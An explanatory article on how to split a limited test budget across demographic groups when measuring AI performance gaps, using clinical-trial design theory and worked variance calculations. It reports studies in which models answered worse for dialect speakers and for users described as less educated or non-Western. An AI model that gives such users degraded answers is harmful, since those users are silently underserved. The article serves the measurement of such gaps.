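# How to split a fixed test budget across demographic groups when measuring AI performance gaps

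## What a performance gap is and why the split of the test set matters

A performance gap, or disparity, is the difference between how well an AI system works for one group of people and how well it works for another. Evaluators usually measure it by giving the system test items that represent users from each group, scoring the answers, and subtracting one group's score from the other's. Every item takes money or time, so evaluators have a limited number and must decide how many to allocate to each group. Statisticians who design clinical trials face a similar decision when they test whether a treatment works better for some patients than for others, and much of their work applies here.

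For a recent example of a gap, take the experiment by Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, on whether AI assistants do the same work when the same request arrives in a different variety of English. With the original wording, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra completed 52.7% of the conversations in ToolTalk, a benchmark in which the model has to operate software tools for a user. A rule-based program then rewrote the requests with grammatical features of Indian English, and the success rate fell by 14.7 percentage points. At most 50 conversations stood behind each of the two figures, with three runs of each conversation. (The program applied the features as densely as the documentation of the dialect allows, so this is a deliberate worst case and no estimate of what a typical Indian user experiences.)

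Performance gaps also appear between regions. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots for two weeks on multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories, with 350 questions per region. Average accuracy was 79% on stories from the BBC's Hindi service and 89 to 91% on those from its other five regional services. They attribute the lower Hindi accuracy mainly to web search, because the chatbots tended to find English-language pages that reported different details. Each region had its own questions, though, so harder Hindi questions could explain some of the gap.

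The size of a gap also depends heavily on the model. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested models from 2024 by placing a short user biography before each question. Claude 3 Opus answered 95.6% of 1,000 science questions correctly without a biography and 69.3% after the biography of an Iranian user with little education. GPT-4's accuracy did not drop significantly in the same comparison. An evaluator therefore can't reuse an earlier result from a different model and has to measure the gap again.

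### Groups and disaggregated evaluation

A group here means a demographic category of users, such as speakers of a dialect or people over 55. Assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups is usually called disaggregated evaluation. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance and aim at conclusive evidence, from exploratory ones, which look for disparities worth a closer test. In their view, most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations are exploratory because confirmatory ones are so hard to design. The split of the test set matters for both, but a bad split can make a confirmatory evaluation fail outright, because the estimate is too imprecise to support any conclusion.

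Performance gaps are hard to measure for groups with little test data. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) note in *SureMap* that evaluation data is scarce and that groups at the intersection of several attributes, such as race, sex and age, are often tiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes benchmarks as heavily skewed toward English, so there are few test items for speakers of less common languages.

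### How uncertain a measured gap is

Suppose a model passes an item from some group with probability $p$. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, so that the average outcome is $p$. The variance of an outcome is its average squared distance from its mean. A pass lies $1-p$ above the mean and happens with probability $p$; a fail lies $p$ below it and happens with probability $1-p$. The variance is therefore

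$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures spread in the original units. At a pass rate of 50%, the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. At 90%, they are 0.09 and 0.3. Outcomes vary most when the model passes half the time, and hardly at all when it nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

The evaluator estimates $p$ from the pass rate on $n$ items, and another draw of $n$ items would have given a somewhat different rate. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate across repeated draws. For $n$ independent items, the variance of the pass rate is $p(1-p)/n$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

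A gap involves two pass rates, each with its own error. In general the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how far the two estimates move together. If the two groups' items come from independent samples, the covariance is zero and the variances simply add:

$$\text{SE}(\text{gap}) = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

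The variances of the two groups' estimates add even though the gap is a difference, because an unlucky sample from either group shifts the measured gap. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses the same expression to plan audits, adapting the group variance to the auditor's chosen performance measure.

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For example, a single chatbot might answer 350 questions per region and pass 90% for one region and 79% for Hindi, rates like the averages that Suzgun and colleagues report. The standard errors of the two rates are about 1.6 and 2.2 points, and the standard error of the gap is about 2.7 points. The 11-point gap then has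 an interval from roughly 6 to 16 points. With those numbers, evaluators can be fairly confident that the gap exists, but not about how large it is.

If the test had used two separate sets of 50 conversations, the standard error of the ToolTalk gap would be near 10 points by the same formula, so a 14.7-point drop would be weak evidence. Chen and colleagues still reported a statistically significant drop (p < .01), in part because both versions of a request share the same task, so the two estimates are not independent and much of their error cancels.

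### One thousand items, divided two ways

Now suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 independent items. A minority group makes up 7% of users, and the model passes about half of the items from either group. Proportional allocation, which gives each group a share of the test set equal to its share of users, assigns 70 items to the minority and 930 to the majority. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{70} + \frac{0.25}{930}} \approx 0.062,$$

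or 6.2 points. With 500 items for each group it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500} + \frac{0.25}{500}} \approx 0.032,$$

or 3.2 points. The number of items is the same and so is the model. If the measured gap is 10 points, the first design gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 22 points, which leaves open whether there is any gap at all. The second gives an interval from about 4 to 16.

A random sample of real user traffic produces roughly proportional allocation, even if no one chose it deliberately. The table shows results for a few other splits under the same assumptions. It also shows the error in the model's average pass rate over all users, with each group weighted by its share of the user base.

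| Minority items | Majority items | Standard error of the gap (points) | Half-width of its 95% interval (points) | Standard error of the average over all users (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 930 | 6.2 | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 800 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| 300 | 700 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 500 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| 70 | 1,930 | 6.1 | 11.9 | 1.1 |

The last row is probably the most useful for an evaluator considering a bigger test. Adding 1,000 majority items to the proportional design doubles its size but only reduces the standard error of the gap from 6.2 to 6.1 points. The 70 minority items already contribute 93% of the variance, and adding more majority items can't reduce the standard error below 6.0. With proportional shares, an evaluator would need about 3,840 items to match what the equal split achieves with 1,000.

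Increasing the minority items from 70 to 200 removes about three quarters of the excess error relative to an equal split, while going from 300 to 500 reduces the error only slightly. So an evaluator who can't reach an equal split loses little precision by falling somewhat short of it. The equal split is best here only because outcomes vary equally in both groups.

The equal split makes the average over all users less precise, as the last column shows. The standard error of that average is 2.1 points, against 1.6 under proportional allocation, because half the test items go to a group that makes up 7% of users. Proportional allocation is therefore the better design for an evaluator who mainly wants the average. In this example, though, the equal split adds only half a point to the standard error of the average and takes three points off the standard error of the gap.

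### The vocabulary of clinical trials

Suppose a trial of a new drug for high blood pressure enrolls 200 women and 200 men. Half of each sex receives the drug and the other half receives a placebo. The drug is the treatment, and the patients who receive the same thing form an arm, so this trial has a drug arm and a placebo arm. Sex is a covariate, a patient characteristic that the investigators record and that might be related to the result.

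Say blood pressure falls by 12 units on average among women who take the drug and by 2 among women who take the placebo. The effect of the treatment for women is then 10 units. Among men the falls are 8 and 2, so the effect is 6. Statisticians speak of heterogeneous treatment effects when effects differ between people or groups in this way. The treatment-covariate interaction is the amount by which the effect changes with the covariate, here

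$$(12 - 2) - (8 - 2) = 4 \text{ units}.$$

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it depends on four averages instead of two, each with its own error. If individual results have a standard deviation of 10 units within each of the four sets of 100 patients, the standard error of the interaction is $\sqrt{4 \times 10^2/100} = 2$ units. The average effect over both sexes, 8 units, has a standard error of only 1, because each arm pools 200 patients. This trial would establish beyond reasonable doubt that the drug works, but whether it works better for women would remain borderline. This is common in trials, which is why statisticians have separately studied how many patients of each kind to enroll.

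A plain gap in pass rates between two groups is a difference between two averages, like the difference between two arms of a trial, except that nobody assigns users to groups at random. Testing whether a new version of a model helps one group more than another means testing for an interaction, with the new version as the treatment and the group as the covariate.

### Queries, labels and participants

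The $n$ in the formulas is the number of test observations. Depending on the evaluation, $n$ may be limited by the available model queries, human labels, or human participants, and these limits call for somewhat different planning.

Agents use up a query budget fastest because a single test item can take many calls to the model. Chen and colleagues prepared up to 15 versions of each request (the original, ten changes of style and four dialects) and ran every agent task three times. For the 90 office tasks they took from the WorkBench benchmark, that means up to 4,050 runs per model. They ran WorkBench on only one of their three models because the full set of style changes exceeded their computing budget. Outside auditors face a similar limit when they have to pay the developer for every query.

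A label is a judgment about an answer, typically whether it is correct or how good it is. A model's answers may be cheap to generate, while the people who can score them are expensive. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that less fluent English prompts get worse answers. With 5,000 prompts per model, the experiment called for about 170,000 answers, and two people scored 100 of them. Another language model scored the whole set, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the average human score on those 100. The human scores alone would have been too few to compare groups, because 50 pass/fail labels for each of two groups, at pass rates near 50%, give a gap with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

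Some measures don't need such labels. Singh and colleagues give the example of the share of people in each group for whom a model predicts a positive outcome, which an auditor can calculate from the predictions. The auditor still has to know each person's group, which can also be expensive to find out.

Participants are the scarcest of all. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people use a customer-service agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Each participant did four tasks, which were expected to take 35 to 40 minutes. The researchers planned to recruit about 40 people for every combination of dialect and age group, but could recruit only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers aged 55 and over.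 Those 22 people had 88 conversations, which at the group's success rate of 33.4% gives a standard error of about 5 points. That figure understates the uncertainty because it treats the conversations as independent, and four conversations with one person provide less information than four with different people.

The type of budget also determines when the evaluator has to choose the split. An evaluator who is short of labels can run the model on a large pool of prompts first and then decide which answers to send to the annotators, but one who is short of participants has to set recruitment targets before seeing any results, and may be unable to meet the target for one group. Language models that simulate users would be a cheap substitute for participants, but Seshadri and colleagues found them least reliable for the people who were hardest to recruit. The success rates they produced were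 off by an average of 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

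## Naming the quantity and matching it to a trial design

Before dividing a test budget, an evaluator has to decide which quantity to estimate. Someone who asks whether a new model serves older users worse may want to know whether its pass rate is lower for them than for younger users, whether that gap is wider than the old model's, or whether the same request gets a worse answer when the user mentions being 70. These quantities have different variances, and results from trial design apply to only some of them.

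The measured change in a gap also depends on the scale. Suppose an old model fails on 20% of one group's items and 10% of another's, and a new model halves both error rates. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5, while the ratio of the error rates stays at 2. Either scale is defensible, but an evaluator who picks one after seeing the results can choose whether the new model looks fairer. The calculations below use percentage points.

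### The interaction model

Much of the work on optimal trials for different kinds of patients starts from one regression. In the version that Zhang, Khademi and Song (2022), in *Min-Max Optimal Design of Two-Armed Trials with Side Information*, use, a patient's outcome $y$ is

$$y = z^\top\alpha + x\,z^\top\beta + \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the arm, coded $+1$ for one treatment and $-1$ for the other. The vector $z$ is a 1 followed by the patient's covariates, and $z^\top\beta$ is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by its coefficient. $z^\top\alpha$ is the part of the outcome that is the same in both arms, $x\,z^\top\beta$ is the part that depends on the treatment, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

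The blood pressure trial from the previous section fits this form. The drug lowered blood pressure by 12 units in women and 8 in men, and the placebo lowered it by 2 in both. With women coded as $+1$ and men as $-1$, the coefficients are $\alpha = (6, 1)$ and $\beta = (4, 1)$. The effect $z^\top\beta$ is then $4+1=5$ for women and $4-1=3$ for men. The difference between drug and placebo is twice this effect, 10 units for women and 6 for men, because $x$ moves from $-1$ to $+1$. The second entry of $\beta$ is the interaction, which would be zero if the drug worked equally well for both sexes.

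### Assigning patients to minimize the largest variance

Zhang and colleagues want to recommend a treatment to each future patient according to the sign of the estimated $z^\top\beta$, so the estimate has to be good for every type of patient. They start with $n$ patients whose covariates they know, and look for the assignment that makes the least precise estimate as precise as possible:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_n \in \{-1,1\}} \;\max_{z}\; \text{Var}(z^\top\hat\beta).$$

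Let $H$ be the table of covariates, with one row per patient, and $D$ the diagonal matrix of the assignments $x_i$. The variance is

$$\text{Var}(z^\top\hat\beta) = \sigma^2\, z^\top\!\left(H^\top H - H^\top D H\,(H^\top H)^{-1} H^\top D H\right)^{-1}\! z.$$

The matrix $H^\top H$ depends only on who enrolled. The matrix $H^\top D H$ measures how much the two arms differ in size and in the totals and cross-products of their covariates, and it is zero when the arms match exactly. An exact match therefore gives a variance of $\sigma^2 z^\top(H^\top H)^{-1}z$, the lowest any assignment can achieve.

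With a single yes/no covariate, the solution is to divide each group equally between the arms. The variance of $z^\top\hat\beta$ for a group of $n_g$ patients is then $\sigma^2/n_g$. In a trial with 28 women and 372 men, the largest variance is $\sigma^2/28$. With 200 of each, it would be $\sigma^2/200$, about a seventh as large, but the investigators could achieve that only by enrolling different people.

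The problem gets hard when there are too many covariates for the arms to match on all of them. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways to assign 100 patients to two arms. Twenty yes/no covariates define about a million types of patient. The type with the largest variance can change with the assignment, so every candidate assignment needs its own search for the worst case. The matrix inverse also rules out a simple formula for how the variance depends on the assignment.

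Zhang and colleagues replace the variance with an approximation that works well when patients far outnumber covariates and the arms are nearly balanced. Their exact algorithm for this simpler problem adds the worst patient types one at a time and becomes impractical beyond about 150 patients and 30 covariates. A faster method averages over the enrolled patients instead of searching for the worst type.

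A case study used records of 1,476 patients on warfarin, a drug against blood clots, to compute a hypothetical split between a low and a high dose. This required no outcome data, because apart from the constant $\sigma^2$ the variance formula needs only the covariates, here 21 columns that include age, weight, race, other drugs and two genes. The fast method gave a largest variance of 0.8265, which is 3% below the median of 0.8522 for 100 random splits. A random split would have needed about 46 more patients to do roughly as well. Across 1,000 simulated patient profiles, the variance fell by 1 to 8%.

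The gain was much larger in a small trial. With 100 randomly chosen patients and 17 covariate columns, the largest variance was 7.00 for the exact algorithm, 7.17 for the fast one, and 9.23 for the median random split. Optimization cut the variance by about a quarter because chance imbalances between the arms matter more when there are few patients per covariate.

### How much better than random assignment?

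In *Optimal Design of Controlled Experiments for Personalized Decision Making*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extend the problem to more than two treatments. They minimize the largest variance across all treatments and user types, and show that this is equivalent to E-optimality, a standard criterion that maximizes information about the least precisely estimated combination of coefficients.

One simulation divided 200 users among four treatments. When half of the users had each trait, the optimized assignment often improved on the median random one by around 20%. When only 10% had each trait, the improvement often reached 50 to 200%, equivalent to cutting the largest variance by a third to two thirds. At 10%, only 20 users have a given trait, or five per treatment on average, and random assignment can easily leave one treatment with only two or three.

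Their solver found no feasible assignment within 300 seconds for more than about 400 users or 10 treatments. With only a few groups, though, an experimenter can probably get most of the benefit without a solver by randomizing within each group so that equal numbers of the group's members receive each treatment.

*Optimality in Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (Morrison and Owen, 2022) also supports simple randomization. A tie-breaker design gives the treatment to everyone with a high score, withholds it from everyone with a low score and randomizes those in between, as a university might do with scholarships. Morrison and Owen use the same interaction model and judge designs by D-optimality. A D-optimal design minimizes the determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix, and therefore the volume of their joint confidence region. They prove that the D-optimal design for the treatment-effect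 coefficients is also D-optimal for the whole regression.

They also prove that if the subjects are a random draw from some population, assigning everyone by a fair coin maximizes the determinant of the expected information. Making the probability of treatment depend on the covariates cannot improve on this, although some other rules do equally well. The proof assumes outcomes are equally noisy in both arms.

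The even split is no longer optimal when the two arms follow different models. Frieri (2025), in *D-Optimal Designs for Comparative Experiments*, considers a new drug whose effect varies between patients and a control that works the same for everyone. With one yes/no covariate, there are three averages to estimate, two for the new drug and one for the control. The D-optimal design assigns a third of the patients to each, so two thirds receive the new drug. With two such covariates, the new drug's share rises to three quarters. An even split between the arms has an efficiency of up to 0.94 with one covariate, so at best it wastes about 6% of the patients. With two covariates, Frieri's formula gives an efficiency of at most 0.88.

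### What an evaluator gets to choose

In all of these designs, the experimenter takes the covariates as given and chooses the arm. Frieri states that a patient's covariates are outside the investigator's control. Li and colleagues cite earlier designs in which the experimenter chooses both, but they consider this unrealistic when the experimenter has to work with whichever users can be recruited.

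An evaluator of AI models is mostly in the opposite position. The main decision is how many prompts to use from each group, which corresponds to the mix of patients in a trial. When the evaluator can run every model on every prompt, there is no need to assign prompts to arms, and the assignment problem that Zhang and colleagues address disappears. A patient can't take both the drug and the placebo from the same starting state, but every model can answer the same unchanged prompt.

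How much of the trial literature remains useful depends on the evaluator's question. Four cases cover most evaluations.

### One model's gap between groups

The most common question is how much worse a single model does for one group than for another. This question involves no treatment, so the term $x\,z^\top\beta$ drops out of the regression and leaves $y = z^\top\alpha + \varepsilon$. The gap is part of $\alpha$, which trial designers treat as a nuisance parameter. Their results on treatment assignment do not help here, and the problem is an ordinary comparison of two samples whose sizes the evaluator chooses.

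Say each answer has variance $s^2$ in both groups, and each group gets half of the $n$ answers. The variance of the gap is

$$\frac{s^2}{n/2} + \frac{s^2}{n/2} = \frac{4s^2}{n}.$$

When the variances differ between groups, an unequal split can do better than an equal one, and simple formulas give the group sizes. A gap of this kind includes the effects of everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, such as the possibly harder Hindi questions in the news test by Suzgun and colleagues.

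### Two models compared across groups

An evaluator who asks whether a new model narrows the gap is asking about a true interaction. The model is the treatment, the group is the covariate, and the quantity is

$$(\text{new} - \text{old})_{\text{group 1}} - (\text{new} - \text{old})_{\text{group 2}}.$$

If every answer comes from a different prompt, $n$ answers in four equal cells put $n/4$ in each. The four variances add up to

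$$4 \times \frac{s^2}{n/4} = \frac{16s^2}{n},$$

four times the variance of a simple gap. With 1,000 answers and pass rates near 50%, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points instead of 3.2. Changes in a gap also tend to be smaller than the gap itself. If the new model closes half of a 10-point gap, the change is 5 points, and detecting it as reliably as the original gap takes 16 times as many answers: four times for the larger variance and another four because the effect is half the size.

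Running both models on the same prompts recovers some of this cost. The $n$ answers then come from $n/2$ prompts, $n/4$ per group. For each prompt the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's. If $r$ is the correlation between the two scores, the variance of this difference is $2s^2(1-r)$, because whatever makes a prompt hard for both models cancels. Averaging over $n/4$ prompts and comparing the two groups gives

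$$2 \times \frac{2s^2(1-r)}{n/4} = \frac{16s^2}{n}(1-r).$$

The table shows this for pass rates near 50%. The last column gives the number of answers needed to lower the standard error to 3.2 points, the value for a simple gap with 1,000 answers.

| Correlation $r$ between the models' scores | Standard error with 1,000 answers (points) | Answers needed for 3.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or separate prompts) | 6.3 | 4,000 |
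| 0.25 | 5.5 | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2,000 |
| 0.75 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 400 |

For pass/fail scores, if each model passes half of the prompts and the two disagree on a share $d$ of the prompts, then $r = 1 - 2d$. Two models that disagree on a quarter of the prompts therefore have $r = 0.5$. Successive versions of one model may well agree more often than that, and pairing helps most when comparing them.

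Pairing helps even more when prompts are limited. Suppose an evaluator has $m$ prompts and can run as many queries as needed. Giving each prompt to only one model results in a variance of $16s^2/m$, while giving every prompt to both results in $8s^2(1-r)/m$. Even at $r = 0$, pairing halves the variance, because each prompt provides two answers.

Estimating an interaction, here the difference between two chatbots' gaps, takes many test questions, but it can remove the effect of question difficulty. If the Hindi questions in the news test are harder by the same number of points for both chatbots, that difficulty cancels when an evaluator subtracts one gap from the other. It doesn't cancel if one chatbot does better on hard questions in any language, so a difference between the gaps could still come from difficulty instead of Hindi.

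### The same request with the group cue swapped

In some experiments, the evaluator puts a group cue in the prompt. Chen and colleagues rewrote requests in Indian English, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues put user biographies before questions. The group cue is the treatment $x$, and the base request corresponds to the patient in a clinical trial. The covariates $z$ are features of the request, such as its topic or length.

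Each base request can appear with both cues, which corresponds to a patient who receives both treatments. With $n$ answers from $n/2$ requests, the variance of the average cue effect is

$$\frac{2s^2(1-r)}{n/2} = \frac{4s^2}{n}(1-r),$$

where $r$ is now the correlation between the scores of the two versions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, for example, a correlation of 0.67 would reduce the standard error of the 14.7-point drop from about 10 points to about 5.7, which is small enough for $p < .01$.

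Because the evaluator sets the cue, the result is a causal effect in the same sense as in a trial. It differs from the gap in the first case because it holds the request fixed, which excludes any difference in what the groups ask for. A model can perform equally well whichever cue it is given and still fail one group more often because that group's members bring harder tasks.

An evaluator may also want to estimate an interaction, such as whether a dialect lowers accuracy more in office tasks than in science questions. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the variance is again $16s^2(1-r)/n$. The difference between two models' cue effects has the same variance if both models answer both versions of every request and all four scores for a request are equally correlated.

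Frieri's result applies to experiments with a neutral baseline. Two cued versions and one version without a cue give three averages to estimate, as does a trial with two kinds of patient on a new drug and a uniform control. The D-optimal design gives each version a third of the answers, and an evaluator who runs all three versions of every base request gets this split automatically. In such a crossed design, the evaluator also has to choose how many base requests to use and how often to repeat them.

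### Real users who each try one model

Sometimes only people can provide the data, as in the customer-service study by Seshadri and colleagues. An evaluator comparing two agents could hardly ask everyone to do the same tasks twice, because participants would already know how to solve them the second time. Each person therefore tries one agent, so this is an ordinary trial and the results on assignment apply directly. With one score per participant, the variance of the interaction is $16s^2/n$, without the factor $(1-r)$.

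In a trial, the counterpart of $r$ is the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two treatments. Tipton and Mamakos (2023), in *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects*, point out that this correlation is unknowable because investigators see only one of the two outcomes. An evaluator who runs two models on the same prompts can calculate $r$ from the scores.

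A coin flip is good enough for a large study with few covariates, but optimized assignment matters more for small groups. The study by Seshadri and colleagues included 22 older speakers of African American Vernacular English. Assigning each of them to one of two models by coin flip would have a 13% chance of producing a split at least as uneven as 7 to 15, which raises the variance of the comparison within that group by 15% or more. Assigning 11 to each model avoids this with no downside. However, the group is still small, and at four conversations per person the difference between the two models in this group would have a standard error of at least 10 points.

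Developers often release a new model to some customers first, such as those who pay the most. If the developer randomizes which of the remaining customers get the new model, the rollout resembles a tie-breaker design. Morrison and Owen's results imply that such a rollout provides less information about who benefits than randomizing everyone would, because it makes the model a customer gets depend on the customer's characteristics.

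Participants usually arrive one at a time, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the investigator knows all the covariates in advance. Frieri instead assigns each new arrival with a biased coin, which gives a higher probability to the assignment that would leave the design closer to its target. In Frieri's simulations with yes/no covariates, this improved efficiency over ordinary randomization by more than 7% with one covariate and around 13% with two. Wei, Ma and Wang (2023) develop experiments that also adapt to participants' outcomes, to learn how treatment effects differ between people.

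### Choosing whom to enroll

In the first three cases, the most useful trial-design research is on recruitment. Investigators have often tried to recruit samples that resemble the population, so that the average treatment effect (ATE) in the sample carries over to it. Tipton (2021), in *Beyond generalization of the ATE*, shows that a different recruitment strategy gives more precise estimates of moderators, the covariates that change a treatment's effect. The two goals trade off, just as splitting test items equally between groups makes the estimate of the gap more precise but the estimate of the average over all users less precise.

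*Where To Experiment* finds the same conflict in choosing where to run a study. It derives bounds on the error in estimating the average effect and the effects for particular kinds of people, and the two aims lead to different choices of sites. *Jointly Optimal Design for Experiments Investigating Main and Moderation Effects*, a conference paper from April 2026, seeks a compromise in multisite trials by choosing the sample allocation that maximizes statistical power for both kinds of effect under a fixed budget.

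Tipton and Mamakos work out what a sample should look like if the aim is to predict the effect for each member of a target population. With one covariate, and if the covariate has the same relationship to the effect in both populations, the part of the average squared error that comes from estimating the model is proportional to

$$1 + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_A^2} + \left(\frac{\mu_B - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}\right)^2,$$

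where $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of the covariate in the population that supplies the sample, and $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B$ are those in the target population. A sample that matches the target in both respects gives a value of 2. A sample with the right mean and too little variation does worse, and one with more variation than the target does better. They therefore recommend matching the variances as well as the means, or deliberately recruiting a more varied sample than the population.

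For an evaluator, the covariate is group membership, coded 1 for the minority and 0 for everyone else. If the minority makes up a share $q$ of the test set, the covariate's variance is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.065 at 7% and 0.25 at 50%. The variance of an estimated interaction is inversely proportional to $q(1-q)$, so moving from a proportional to an equal split reduces it by almost three quarters. The variance of a simple gap falls by the same proportion, as in the earlier example with 1,000 items. But the last term of the formula grows as the test set departs from the user base, so the best minority share for estimating error averaged over all users lies between 7% and 50%.

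A sample can look representative and still have too little variation. Tipton and Mamakos reanalyzed the plan for a trial of a math-teaching platform in 80 North Carolina schools. By a standard index that emphasizes averages, these schools resembled American schools almost as closely as a random sample would. But they varied less, so even after reweighting, it would have taken 113 North Carolina schools to predict the platform's effect in schools across the country as precisely as 80 schools drawn from the whole country. An evaluator who collects a minority group's prompts from one website or region could lose precision in the same way if a model's performance depends on characteristics that hardly vary there.

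Estimating separate effects also does more harm than good below a minimum sample size. In one of their calculations, the variance of the treatment effect was 40% of the variance of outcomes. With 20 units per arm, a single covariate had to explain at least 34% of the variation in the effect for predictions using it to be more accurate than predicting the average effect for everyone. With 100 units per arm, it had to explain at least 8%. An evaluator with only a few dozen prompts per group may likewise predict each group's benefit from a model upgrade more accurately by assuming that all groups benefit equally, even when they don't.

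## Choosing the split when each group's variance is known

The best split depends on whether the evaluator wants a precise estimate of a single gap, every group's error rate, or the average over all users. If the test items are independent and the evaluator knows the variance of each group's outcomes, a simple formula gives the best split for each goal.

One example will serve for all of them. An evaluator has 2,000 items to test a single model, whose users fall into four groups:

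| Group | Share of users | Error rate | Standard deviation of an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 0.300 |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 0.357 |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 0.400 |
| 4 | 5% | 30% | 0.458 |

Proportional allocation assigns 1,400, 300, 200 and 100 items to the four groups, and an equal split assigns 500 to each. The standard deviations are known here, but in practice the evaluator has to estimate them, usually from a small pilot.

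### One gap between two groups

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the standard deviations of the outcomes in two groups, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of items, which add up to $n$. The variance of the gap is

$$\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}.$$

One more item in the first group lowers this by about $s_1^2/n_1^2$, and one more in the second lowers it by about $s_2^2/n_2^2$. As long as these amounts differ, the evaluator can gain by moving an item from one group to the other. At the best split they are equal, so

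$$\frac{n_1}{n_2} = \frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

Neyman allocation samples each group in proportion to its standard deviation. For two groups with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a total of $n$ samples, the variance of the estimated gap is $(s_1+s_2)^2/n$. Pin, Baas and colleagues (2025), in *Is 1:1 Always Most Powerful?*, trace the method to papers by Tschuprow in 1923 and Neyman in 1934.

If the evaluator in the example cared only about the gap between groups 1 and 4, the rule would assign 791 items to group 1, 1,209 to group 4 and none to the other two. The standard error would be 1.70 percentage points, compared with 1.73 if groups 1 and 4 each had 1,000 items.

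The relevant standard deviation depends on the performance measure. For the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that a model identifies, Singh and colleagues give the variance per item as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m},$$

where $p$ is the true positive rate and $m$ is the share of the group's items that are actual positives. The other items provide no information about this rate. Suppose a content filter catches 80% of harmful posts in each of two dialects, but harmful posts make up 40% of the sample in one dialect and 10% in the other. The second standard deviation is twice the first, so the second dialect should get two thirds of the items even though the filter works equally well for both. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many observations to audit a gap in true positive rates as to audit a gap in the share of positive predictions.

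### More than two groups

Many goals with several groups amount to minimizing a weighted sum of variances,

$$\sum_k w_k\,\frac{s_k^2}{n_k},$$

where the weight $w_k$ is larger for groups whose precision matters more. By the same argument as before, $w_k s_k^2/n_k^2$ has to be equal for all groups at the best split. This gives

$$n_k = n\,\frac{\sqrt{w_k}\,s_k}{\sum_j \sqrt{w_j}\,s_j},$$

and the weighted sum is then $\left(\sum_k \sqrt{w_k}\,s_k\right)^2/n$.

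If all weights are 1, the split is again the Neyman allocation, with 396, 471, 528 and 605 items in the example. It minimizes the sum of the variances of the four error rates. It also minimizes the average variance of the six gaps between pairs of groups, because each group appears in three of them.

To estimate the average error rate over all users, an evaluator has to weight each group's variance by $q_k^2$, where $q_k$ is the group's share of users. The rule becomes $n_k \propto q_k s_k$, and the split in the example is 1,287, 328, 245 and 140. Survey statisticians also call this version Neyman allocation, which can mislead an evaluator who takes the formula from a sampling textbook or software package to measure gaps. This version is meant for the population average, and in the example the estimated gap between groups 1 and 4 has a standard error of 4.0 points. *Fairness Auditing with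 Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) uses the survey version as an idealized benchmark for audits in which several auditors share their queries, and finds that simpler sampling methods are often effective.

Many evaluations compare several groups with one reference group, such as speakers of Standard American English. With $K$ groups there are $K-1$ such gaps. The reference group's variance is part of every one of them, so its weight is $K-1$ while the others have weight 1. The reference group therefore gets an extra factor of $\sqrt{K-1}$:

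$$n_{\text{ref}} \propto \sqrt{K-1}\;s_{\text{ref}}, \qquad n_k \propto s_k \text{ for the other groups.}$$

*Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Chandereng, Wei and Chappell, 2018) derives this for trials that compare several doses of a drug with a control. If all groups are equally variable, the reference group should get 37% of the items with four groups in total and 25% with ten. Splitting the items equally instead increases the average variance of the comparisons by 7% with four groups and 25% with ten.

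In the example, with group 1 as the reference, the split is 599, 412, 461 and 528 items. An equal split gives only 2% more variance on average over the three comparisons, while ordinary Neyman allocation gives 6% more. Neyman allocation assigns group 1 the fewest items because its outcomes vary least, even though every comparison uses that group.

An evaluator may also want to compare groups on several measures, such as accuracy and refusal rate. For survey estimates, *Optimal Two‐Phase Sampling Designs for Generalized Raking Estimators* replaces the standard deviation in the survey formula with the square root of a weighted average of the group's variances on the different measures. The same substitution works for gaps. The evaluator has to choose the weights carefully, because otherwise a measure scored from 0 to 100 would dominate one scored from 0 to 1.

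### Making the least precise estimate as precise as possible

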